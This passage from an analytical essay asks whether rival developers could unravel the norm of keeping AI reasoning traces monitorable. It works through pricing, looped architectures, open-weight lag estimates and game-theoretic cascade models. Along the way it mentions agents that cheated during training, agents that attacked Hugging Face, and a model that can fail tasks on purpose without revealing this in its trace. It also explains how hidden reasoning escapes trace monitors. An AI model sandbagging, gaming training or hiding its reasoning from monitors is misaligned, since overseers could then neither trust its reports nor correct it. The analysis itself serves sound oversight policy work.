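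Participants have also unintentionally broken the norm's best-known rule, which is not to train on the content of the trace. In reinforcement learning, another model often grades the answer, and the software is supposed to remove the trace before grading. If a fault leaves the trace in, the grader's assessment of the reasoning affects the reward.

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller models, and its Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of not grading traces and promised better internal checks. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the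 extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

OpenAI restated its commitment against direct pressure in March, when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had already broken that commitment in some of the model's training, apparently without knowing. Any effect on controllability must have been small. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its trace in only 0.3% of cases at a length of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The lowest score in the accompanying study was 0.1%, for DeepSeek R1, whose developer had deliberately applied a harmlessness reward to the trace.

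Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once, including with Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests that these accidents may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning traces than OpenAI's models did. This is plausible but untested, since the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

These accidents affect how much weight to give OpenAI's assurance that training put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning trace. The company had believed the same about GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its checks may have improved, but outsiders can't examine the training runs. If another participant has reported no such accident, its software may have worked, or it may not have checked.

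Outside testers have also had trouble with reasoning traces. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full traces only with OpenAI's models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare with others. It also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, so an OpenAI monitor might miss what an OpenAI agent leaves out.

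### Whether an outside release prompted the choice

The accidental grading came from faults in the companies' own software, so competitors aren't needed to explain it. The reported design of Astra was a choice, so outside developers could in principle have influenced it. But neither Pachocki's reply nor the main criticisms in September attributed the design to a release from DeepSeek, ByteDance or any other outside developer.

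OpenAI also did not need to learn the technique from a rival. Raschka traces looping to the 2018 Universal Transformer paper. According to *The Information*, the 2025 position paper cited research on latent reasoning similar to what OpenAI used in Astra, so the researchers who wrote it knew of the method when they warned about it. OpenAI's engineers could have studied ByteDance's Ouro, which was published by October 2025, but no public evidence shows that they did. Nanbeige's looped model appeared in July 2026, probably too late to affect a model that OpenAI released in early September.

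Commentators give mostly internal motives. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when business customers were complaining about their AI bills. Those savings come from research models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much looping saves in Astra. Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data, which would mean the architecture contributed only modestly.

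One advantage Kahn mentions is that outsiders find it harder to distil a model that writes down less of its reasoning. This gives OpenAI a possible reason to welcome shorter traces, though Kahn describes it as a property of the design rather than as OpenAI's motive. Looping would also add little protection, because OpenAI already withholds Astra's raw traces from customers.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone inside the company argued for building Astra without recurrence, or what it would have given up by doing so. The Forum's "all else equal" depends on how much that was. OpenAI placed little value on monitorability if the alternative was a slightly more expensive model, but a much weaker model would have been a real sacrifice.

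## How competition from outside reaches developers who keep the norm

Developers that keep their models' reasoning readable compete with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, which sell or give away their own models. These rivals can put pressure on them by catching up in capability, charging less, or publishing methods that are tempting to copy. Their progress also lets executives and politicians argue that restraint would hand the lead to China. Competitive pressure rarely comes from a single release, and OpenAI's reported design for Astra has no known cause outside the company.

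### How closely outsiders follow

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The scores are rough, and K2.6's error range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

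Other methods give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached several of the same scores as OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months later. The analysis found a larger gap on private benchmarks, whose questions are harder for developers to train on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for particular skills, and AISI has published an estimate for cyberattacks.

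| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, on a model from June 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
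| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |

The sources also disagree about the trend. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that the gap in cyberattack skills had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Four months is therefore at the short end of the published range.

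Epoch's May estimate predates Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. K3 immediately took first place on a leaderboard for web interface design, where people vote between two models' work. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the chess-style rating scale such leaderboards use, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer K3 to Fable 5 about 57% of the time. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%. Participants therefore faced a competitor that had overtaken them in one kind of coding work but was still far behind in advanced mathematics.

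Participants also have closer rivals than these outside developers. In Epoch's May data, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were within about 2 points of one another, and Kimi K2.6 was more than 4 points below the lowest of them. If OpenAI worries that a small loss of capability would lose it customers, it has more reason to worry about Google and Anthropic than about Moonshot.

### What a four-month lead can pay for

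Suppose a participant is four months ahead of an outsider, and keeping reasoning readable slows the participant's progress by 10% while the outsider continues at full speed. The participant loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month, so the outsider catches up after 40 months. If the slowdown is 25%, it takes 16 months. An eight-month lead would double both periods.

A participant's lead could also shrink only once. A participant that gives up a method worth one month of progress falls from four months ahead of an outsider to three, and stays there if both companies improve at the same rate. Outsiders may also slow down. If they learn partly by distilling participants' models, a slower leader gives them less to learn from.

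If participants have only a short lead over outside developers, they can make a small sacrifice to keep the norm but not a large one. The size of the sacrifice would depend on how efficient hidden reasoning is.

### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Nobody has published figures for how much keeping the norm sets back a frontier-scale model. The existing figures come from much smaller models and differ more than tenfold when converted into months of progress.

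Kahn cites the highest saving, 50% to 90% of computing power, for looped models. But Raschka explains that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation and cache as running 44 separate layers once, so this kind of looping saves only the memory for weights. The savings Kahn cites therefore can't come from repeating layers alone, and probably depend on which ordinary model the researchers chose for comparison.

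Some experiments suggest that the benefits of looping run out quickly. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers got only small gains from running their model's layers more than twice, while training became slower and less stable. In a 2025 study of models that decide how many loops each token needs, ordinary models did better at the smallest size. The looped models matched them at larger sizes and often did better on small training budgets, but several results were very close at the largest budget.

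*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. A reader's comment below the post reports about 30% faster computation from another looped model, which has 20 billion parameters. Both the 1.38 and 30% figures are second-hand. The full-bandwidth transformer has a hidden channel beside its written tokens, and Wang and colleagues' experiments imply that an ordinary model needs roughly 17% more training computation to match it.

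A saving in computation can be converted into months with one assumption about growth. Let g be the factor by which a developer's effective training computation grows each year, counting both additional chips and better methods. If a readable model needs c times as much computation as a less readable one of equal ability, the delay in months is

m = 12 × ln c / ln g.

The table shows the delay for two illustrative growth rates.

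| Saving from hidden reasoning | c | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the full-bandwidth experiments | 1.17 | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |
| Low end of Kahn's range | 2 | 3.6 months | 6 months |
| High end of Kahn's range | 10 | 12 months | 20 months |

A participant with a four-month lead could keep its models' reasoning readable and still hold most of that lead if the lowest estimate is right, but it would fall well behind if the highest is right. The lowest estimate rests on a clearer comparison, but it comes from models with about a billion parameters, and no one outside the frontier laboratories can check whether the saving grows or shrinks in larger models.

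Besides the cost of training, developers pay to run their models, and a model that writes less costs less to run. But avoiding loops does not fully protect the reasoning trace. Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps, so a participant could pay to avoid hidden reasoning and still see its models' traces shrink as they improve.

### Competing on price

At its release, Kimi K3 cost much less per token than its American rivals. R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks* gives prices of $15 per million output tokens for K3, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Developers usually bill the reasoning trace as output, so it is an obvious place to save money.

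A task that needs a 20,000-token reasoning trace and a 5,000-token answer costs $1.25 in output at Fable 5's price and about 38 cents at K3's. To match K3's cost without lowering its price per token, Anthropic would have to cut the total to 7,500 tokens. If the answer stayed the same length, the trace would shrink by almost 90%, to 2,500 tokens. Anthropic could instead keep the full trace by charging less per token and accepting a smaller profit.

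Outside developers face the same pressure. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for its new flagship and that the average cost of a task on its internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba's overseas price per token fell by only 25% from the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. If the test used those prices, the new model must have needed about half as many tokens. That reduction is commercially valuable, but some of the tokens it removed may have been reasoning that a monitor could have used.

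Customers do switch to cheaper models. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and processed about 87% of the top ten's tokens. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its users may care more about price than large companies that buy directly from a developer do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

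Anthropic charges more than three times as much per output token for Fable 5 as Moonshot does for K3, yet Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Many customers evidently pay extra for a better or more trusted model. Token prices also overstate the difference in cost when a cheaper model needs more tokens or attempts, and R&D World notes that K3's costs on real workloads look closer to those of other frontier models.

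### Methods anyone can copy

An open technical report saves other developers from repeating failed experiments. Nanbeige reports that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting a finished model, and that two loops gave the best tradeoff. A participant considering the same design could start from those results.

Nanbeige's developers tried letting the two passes share a cache, which can let hidden reasoning build up from one token to the next. Sharing halved the cache's size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. If this holds for larger models, developers have a performance reason to avoid one of the more opaque variants.

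A participant that has adopted loops can respond to a rival more quickly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared the number of loops in Astra to a dial that OpenAI could turn up later. An ordinary model with more layers requires a new training run, whereas a looped model may need only light fine-tuning to use more loops. *Why OpenAI’s Astra Could Make AI Doom Harder to Prevent* predicts that competition will keep pushing up the number of loops if hidden computation makes models more capable.

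A small increase in recurrence could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites research in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could complete without a reasoning trace. The post's author isn't confident in the number and expects repeated layers to add less than new ones. The largest looped model the post mentions uses two loops, which suggests that adding more isn't yet worthwhile, at least at the sizes researchers have published.

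### The argument about China, and Anthropic's change of policy

The political argument is that if a careful American developer slows down, AI will not become safer, because a less careful Chinese developer will take its place. American officials have followed Chinese open models closely. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* quotes an advisory for US lawmakers warning that China had "opted to go all in" on open source. According to Olson's *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Anthropic used a more general version of the argument in June 2026, when it said it could not simply pause work on self-improving AI systems because the "least cautious actors" would catch up.

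Neither example concerns readable reasoning. The nearest precedent for a developer abandoning a safety promise under competitive pressure is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

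A promise to keep reasoning readable could fail in the same way. One company carries the burden, much of the benefit goes to others, and a rival that makes no such promise becomes more competitive. A participant might not even need to rewrite its policy to abandon the promise, since the Frontier Model Forum's phrase "all else equal" already allows it to cite a competitor's progress as a reason.

A company that pauses for four months loses a four-month lead completely, while one that slows by 10% would take more than three years to lose it. Readable traces also benefit the developer by helping it find faults in its own agents.

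On the other hand, a broken promise about traces would be harder to notice than a broken promise to pause. Employees and customers would probably learn whether a company had paused, but a company can make its traces less informative through a series of small choices about length, training and architecture. The damage may also be harder to undo. A company can start a pause at any time, but one whose best model reasons in hidden numbers may have to train another model to get a readable trace back.

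If participants attached Anthropic's condition to a promise to keep reasoning readable, Chinese developers might make little difference to whether they kept it. In Epoch's May data, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were so close that none of the three companies could confidently claim a significant lead. Each could cite the other two as its reason for abandoning the promise.

### When a participant moves first

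Most commentators on Astra worried about pressure in the opposite direction. Olson compares OpenAI's decision to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one country arms itself to feel safe and its rivals arm in response. The experts who told Kahn they feared the precedent were worried about the same escalation. Olson also suggests that OpenAI accepted the risk partly to ease its path to a trillion-dollar stock market listing.

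Neither Olson nor Kahn names a Chinese developer that changed its plans because of Astra. ByteDance and Nanbeige had published looped models before OpenAI released Astra, so they didn't need it to discover the method. A successful frontier model could add evidence that looping is worthwhile at a size few companies can afford to test. But OpenAI's secrecy limits that evidence, because outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from loops.

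Chinese developers may have a stronger reason than OpenAI to save memory. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 high-end chips. If looping made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters, a looped model could match K3 with weights of about 1 terabyte. A telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times says that American limits on chip exports have already pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency and lower running costs. They could adopt looping for that reason, regardless of what OpenAI does.

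### Reasons to keep traces readable

Developers also gain commercially from traces that people can follow. DeepSeek rewrote some of R1's early training examples in a conversational style for product reasons, which suggests it expected users to read the reasoning. A programmer can use the trace to find out why an agent edited the wrong file. According to Kahn, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said it was investing heavily in monitoring traces in real time. A company that can no longer monitor traces may have to supervise its agents more closely or give them less freedom, and either would make them less useful to customers.

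Openness is itself a selling point for many outside developers. Thorbecke writes that free models bring smaller Chinese laboratories prestige and global attention, and that Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than half of open-model downloads. An investor she cites estimated that, among start-ups pitching his firm that used open models, about 80% used Chinese ones. Buyers who can inspect and modify a model have less reason to worry about depending on its developer.

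These motives give developers more reason to keep reasoning visible than to keep it monitorable. ByteDance's open-weight model Ouro shows its reasoning trace, but it also reasons between tokens by running the same layers repeatedly. A company can advertise that it shows all of a model's written reasoning while moving more of the reasoning out of the text. Customers who use the trace to supervise agents are the most likely to object, because they would notice when it stopped explaining what the agents did.

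### Chinese companies begin to withhold weights

Some Chinese companies have started to give up even this openness. By April 2026, Alibaba was offering two new Qwen models only through its own cloud service, and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, published that month, attributes the change to Chinese laboratories' need for revenue, since a company earns little from a model that customers can run themselves. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

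The change was not steady. In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance open source with "security and controllability", both of which Xi Jinping had called for in July.

By November, security had become a more prominent reason. Hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, with possible limits on overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their new models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its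 weights. The timing suggests the government's proposal played a part, but Alibaba also had the commercial motive ChinaTalk had described seven months earlier.

Because Alibaba is withholding Qwen4-Max's weights, independent researchers can no longer run the full model on their own machines, measure how much its answers depend on its trace, or keep a fixed copy to compare with the next version. Alibaba also now has the same motive as OpenAI for hiding raw traces, since a rival could use them to copy a model that Alibaba wants to sell. Withholding the weights doesn't make the model's reasoning less monitorable, though, and Alibaba could even gain some freedom to leave traces unpolished if it stops showing them to users.

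The change also makes the lag of open-weight models a less reliable measure of competition from outside. In Epoch's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, so open models were a fair measure of how close Chinese developers were to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If more Chinese developers keep their best models closed, the measured lag could grow even if their products fall no further behind.

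## Whether defection by outsiders unravels the commitment

Competition from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba can make it more expensive for participants to keep their models' reasoning readable. It is a further step to claim that the norm will collapse unless those companies adopt it too. That claim rests on five premises:

1. Keeping reasoning readable costs a developer capability, speed or money.
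2. Outside developers have promised nothing, so they will stop paying that cost.
3. Participants that go on paying will then lose customers or their lead.
4. At least one participant will respond by dropping the norm.
5. Its departure will make the norm costlier for the rest, who will leave in turn.

If all five are true, a norm that outsiders do not share cannot last.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the general pattern as a race to the bottom. A company that spends less on responsible development improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to spend less too. In the extreme case, they keep cutting spending until winning is barely worth anything. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) makes a similar argument about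 reasoning traces. Everyone might benefit if developers kept monitorable architectures, but any one developer might abandon these for fear that rivals will overtake it.

The premise about cost is probably true, although published estimates differ more than tenfold. The premise about outsiders is weaker, because a company that never endorsed the norm may still follow it in practice. In the tests so far, outside developers' open-weight models are about as easy to monitor as participants' models. These developers were already outsiders when the position paper appeared in July 2025. To start a collapse now, they would have to do something new, such as making their models' reasoning much harder to monitor or winning a far larger market share with models whose reasoning is hidden.

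### Two games with different outcomes

Whether participants would follow outsiders in defecting depends on what each gains by dropping the norm while the other participants keep it. On the pessimistic view, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a prosecutor who makes the same offer to two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both stay silent, they get token sentences, and if both confess, they get early parole. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

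*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that AI development has this structure. It argues that a company benefits from speeding up whatever its competitors do, because first movers gain enormous advantages and companies that fall behind may lose their markets permanently.

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) distinguished this kind of problem from the assurance problem, in which each player prefers to cooperate if enough others do and to stop if they don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by defecting even if it is certain its rivals will cooperate, so a norm needs some penalty or reward to survive. In an assurance problem, it is enough for companies to have good reason to expect cooperation from one another.

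The table uses invented payoffs for a company with a single rival to show how one game can turn into the other. The private benefit is what the company gains from readable reasoning in its own models, regardless of what the rival does.

| Company | Rival | No private benefit | Private benefit of 2 | Private benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the norm | Keeps it | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Drops it | Keeps it | 7 | 7 | 7 |
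| Keeps the norm | Drops it | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Drops it | Drops it | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If keeping the norm brings no private benefit, the company does better by dropping it whether its rival keeps it (7 against 6) or drops it (3 against 0), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a private benefit of 2, the company does better by matching its rival, so this is an assurance game. With a private benefit of 4, it does better by keeping the norm whatever its rival does.

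In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor questions the common assumption that providing a public good is always a prisoner's dilemma. He also studies repeated interactions, in which a player may cooperate so that the others keep cooperating. AI developers are in this position because they decide with each new model how readable to keep its reasoning.

Repetition can also change whether cutting corners is worthwhile. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which companies choose in each round between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. The unsafe choice has the better payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. Over the average race of nine rounds, a company that always develops unsafely moves 13.5 steps instead of nine. But each unsafe choice also raises the company's own risk of a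 setback, so the better choice in each round may not be the best policy for the whole race.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe the leading American developers as if they were in an assurance game. Most appear to consider monitorability important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will do the same. This is a judgement about motives, and no one has measured the payoffs. If it is right, the norm depends mainly on what participants expect of each other and how much each gains from it.

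### What developers gain from reading their own models' traces

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable gets much of the benefit itself, because it uses the traces to find faults in its own products, whereas most of the benefit of a factory's pollution cuts goes to other people. Hashim notes that monitoring helped OpenAI catch misbehaviour while it was training a new model. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has also said its monitoring system would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face if the system had been running at the time.

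Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their safety team at Google DeepMind hopes readable traces will help it study more powerful models, work out why a model did something harmful, and build the monitors that will control later models. Google would lose these benefits if it dropped the norm, whether or not DeepSeek had dropped it first.

OpenAI also uses monitorability in its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Pachocki and his co-authors call it a "core pillar" of those cases. Without readable traces, OpenAI would need other evidence that its systems are safe.

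Non-signatory developers can also have good reason to keep reasoning traces readable, even if they don't know about the norm. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai have all reported agents that tried to cheat during training, and reading the agents' traces is an obvious way to find out how. However, DeepSeek's published countermeasures mostly restrict what its agents can access, so it may value their traces less than OpenAI does.

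A company that considers only its own interests will give up readable reasoning too soon, because it ignores the harm that its models do to other people. It also benefits from readable reasoning only if it reads the traces, which OpenAI failed to do during the Hugging Face attack.

The benefit of keeping traces readable shrinks as they become less informative. GPT-6 Astra can fail at a task on purpose without revealing this in its trace. Such traces are less useful to OpenAI, which then has less reason to preserve what readability remains. Readability could therefore decline inside a single company, even without a rival. Good substitutes for the trace would also reduce the benefit. Shah and Farquhar write that if Google DeepMind loses readable traces, it will probably rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards that work even if a model is untrustworthy.

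### How a cascade would run

Companies differ in how much they gain from readable traces and how exposed they are to competition, so they would not all drop the norm at the same point. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, models how such a varied group behaves. He defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group the person would have to see join first. He adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which people decide whether to leave a neighbourhood based on how many others leave.

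Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead needed to see two rioters before joining, the first would break a window and nobody would follow, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

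In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r.

In this invented example, outside developers hold 20% of the market and five participants hold 16% each. The five participants drop the norm when developers holding 10%, 25%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the market, respectively, have dropped it. If the outsiders drop it, the share reaches 20%, which is enough for the first participant to leave. Its departure raises the share to 36%, and two more departures raise it to 68%. The fourth participant would leave only at 70%, so the last two keep the norm.

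| Who drops the norm first | Participants' thresholds (%) | Share that has dropped it (%) | Participants left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 10, 25, 45, 70, 90 | 20, 36, 52, 68 | 2 |
| Outsiders | 30, 30, 45, 70, 90 | 20 | 5 |
| The participant with the 90% threshold | 10, 25, 45, 70, 90 | 16, 32, 48, 64 | 1 |

Raising the two lowest thresholds to 30% prevents the cascade, although it raises the average threshold only from 48% to 53%. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how interest is distributed within the group. Strong support from most participants is therefore poor evidence that the monitorability norm is stable, because whether a cascade can begin depends on the companies that care least about the norm.

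The last row of the table shows that a cascade can start even when the outsiders keep the norm. In this case, the participant that would have been the last to follow others leaves for its own reasons, perhaps because it has found a cheaper architecture. Its departure sets off almost the same cascade, which ends with only one participant and the outsiders still keeping the norm.

The example probably overstates the outsiders' influence because it weights all market share equally, although participants compete most closely with one another. If participants gave outsiders half as much weight, the outsiders' departure from the norm would count as 10%. The departed share would then rise to 26% and stop at 42%, with three participants still keeping the norm.

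Granovetter's model also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a developer can drop the norm gradually by adding loops or shortening traces. Hashim reports that some people see any such step as "crossing the Rubicon". Such a strict rule makes a departure easier to recognise, but it could also make a cascade more likely if rivals treat one company's small step as permission to abandon the norm altogether.

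People outside the industry would find it hard to identify a real cascade, in which companies let monitorability decline because others had. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulty in monitoring their latest models. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's traces remain legible and informative. The companies may not be following one another, since Anthropic had already raised such concerns about its Mythos-class models before OpenAI released Astra, and all three are building more capable models, which need to write out less of their reasoning. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals wanted from what a group did, and the same caution applies to a simultaneous decline in monitorability.

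### What raises or lowers the thresholds

A simple formula shows where a company's threshold comes from. Let v be what the company gains by keeping the norm, including any benefit to its reputation, and c what it pays while all its rivals keep the norm too. Let p be the extra loss if all its rivals drop it. If this loss grows in proportion to the share x that has dropped the norm, the company keeps it as long as v is at least c + p × x. Its threshold is therefore

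x* = (v − c) / p.

If v is 5, c is 2 and p is 10, in arbitrary units, the company leaves when the share reaches 30%. If v is less than c, it leaves whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If v is greater than c + p, it never leaves.

If hidden reasoning becomes more efficient, raising the cost of keeping reasoning readable (c) from 2 to 4, this company's threshold falls to 10%. Delaney and colleagues argue that the size of this cost, compared with the benefit to society, determines whether voluntary agreements between companies would be enough or governments would have to act.

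The online post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* gives some very rough numbers. In an informal poll of technical AI safety people, the median guess was that hidden reasoning would make models ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human-level general ability, but the guesses varied hugely. The post suggests that developers would probably adopt hidden reasoning despite attempts at coordination if the gain were more than about threefold. If a developer's effective training computation grows tenfold a year, a threefold gain equals nearly six months of progress. That is longer than the four-month lead over open-weight models that Epoch AI measured in May 2026. The respondents were guessing about models that nobody had built, though, so the poll mainly shows how uncertain the efficiency gain is.

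The value of p depends on how far outsiders lag behind the leaders. A developer that is far behind takes few customers from the leaders, even if its models reason more cheaply. As it catches up, participants have more to lose by keeping the norm. If p doubles from 10 to 20, the threshold in the example falls from 30% to 15%. Outsiders can therefore influence participants both by adding to the share that has dropped the norm and by lowering the share that participants will tolerate.

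A company can respond only to departures it knows about. Secrecy can therefore prevent a cascade, but it also makes leaving less risky. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out this effect in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Restraint can last because a firm that speeds up expects its rival to do the same. If the rival takes time L to find out, the first firm has meanwhile built a lead of

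L × (1 − g),

where 1 is full speed and g is the restrained speed. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of development at full speed. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten it.

Their model concerns speed rather than readability, but the same problem arises when a company hides a change in its AI's architecture. Outside developers' architectures are often easier to check than participants', because anyone can study an open-weight model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Such reports could also prevent a cascade that begins with a false rumour.

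Even if an outsider's model could cause a disaster that harms everyone, a participant's own restraint keeps most of its value unless such a disaster is very likely anyway. Suppose that keeping the norm cuts the yearly chance that a participant's model causes a disaster from 2% to 1%, and that outsiders' models have an independent 10% chance of causing one. The total risk falls from 11.8% to 10.9%, so the participant's restraint keeps nine-tenths of its value. It would lose half its value only if the outsiders' risk were 50%.

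In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain, because a disaster ends both firms' profits. The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs,

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α,

where α measures how much a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β how much it falls with its rival's. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the risk is below 0.5, firms cannot sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable, as in an assurance game. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because even a leader whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

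In the model, risk depends only on the more capable firm. In the restrained equilibrium, the trailing firm develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may hold back, provided that safety research is not too far behind. By analogy, outsiders that trail the leaders by several months could ignore the monitorability norm without giving the leaders a reason to abandon it. The analogy is imperfect because an AI model whose reasoning nobody can read can do serious harm without being the most capable in the world.

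### When outsiders could tip the balance

Outsiders matter most when a participant is also about to leave. In the example where the two lowest thresholds are 30%, nobody follows if only the outsiders drop the norm, or if only the participant with the 90% threshold does. But if both drop it, the share that has dropped the norm starts at 36% and rises to 68%, 84% and finally 100%. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes Schelling's main finding as the possibility of several equilibria. The example shows why this matters, because once the outsiders have dropped the norm, one participant's decision determines whether all five participants keep it or none do.

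Participants can reassure each other by disclosing more about their models, but they cannot make promises for outsiders such as DeepSeek. As long as outsiders might drop the norm, the commitment is less able to survive a participant leaving. This is a good reason to bring outsiders in, even if their defection would do no harm by itself.

Outsiders also give participants an excuse. A company that wants to save money by hiding more of its model's reasoning can claim that Chinese competition leaves it no choice. Employees, investors and officials may believe this even if the company has lost no customers to a Chinese rival. Davies and Bearman expect disclosing a decline in monitorability to damage a developer's reputation, but they note that OpenAI released Astra despite acknowledging such a decline. If reputation is already a weak restraint, a convincing excuse could weaken it further. The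 excuse reduces v in the formula, so it can lower a company's threshold even when the competition is imaginary. Anthropic has already cited competitors in weakening its pledge to pause.

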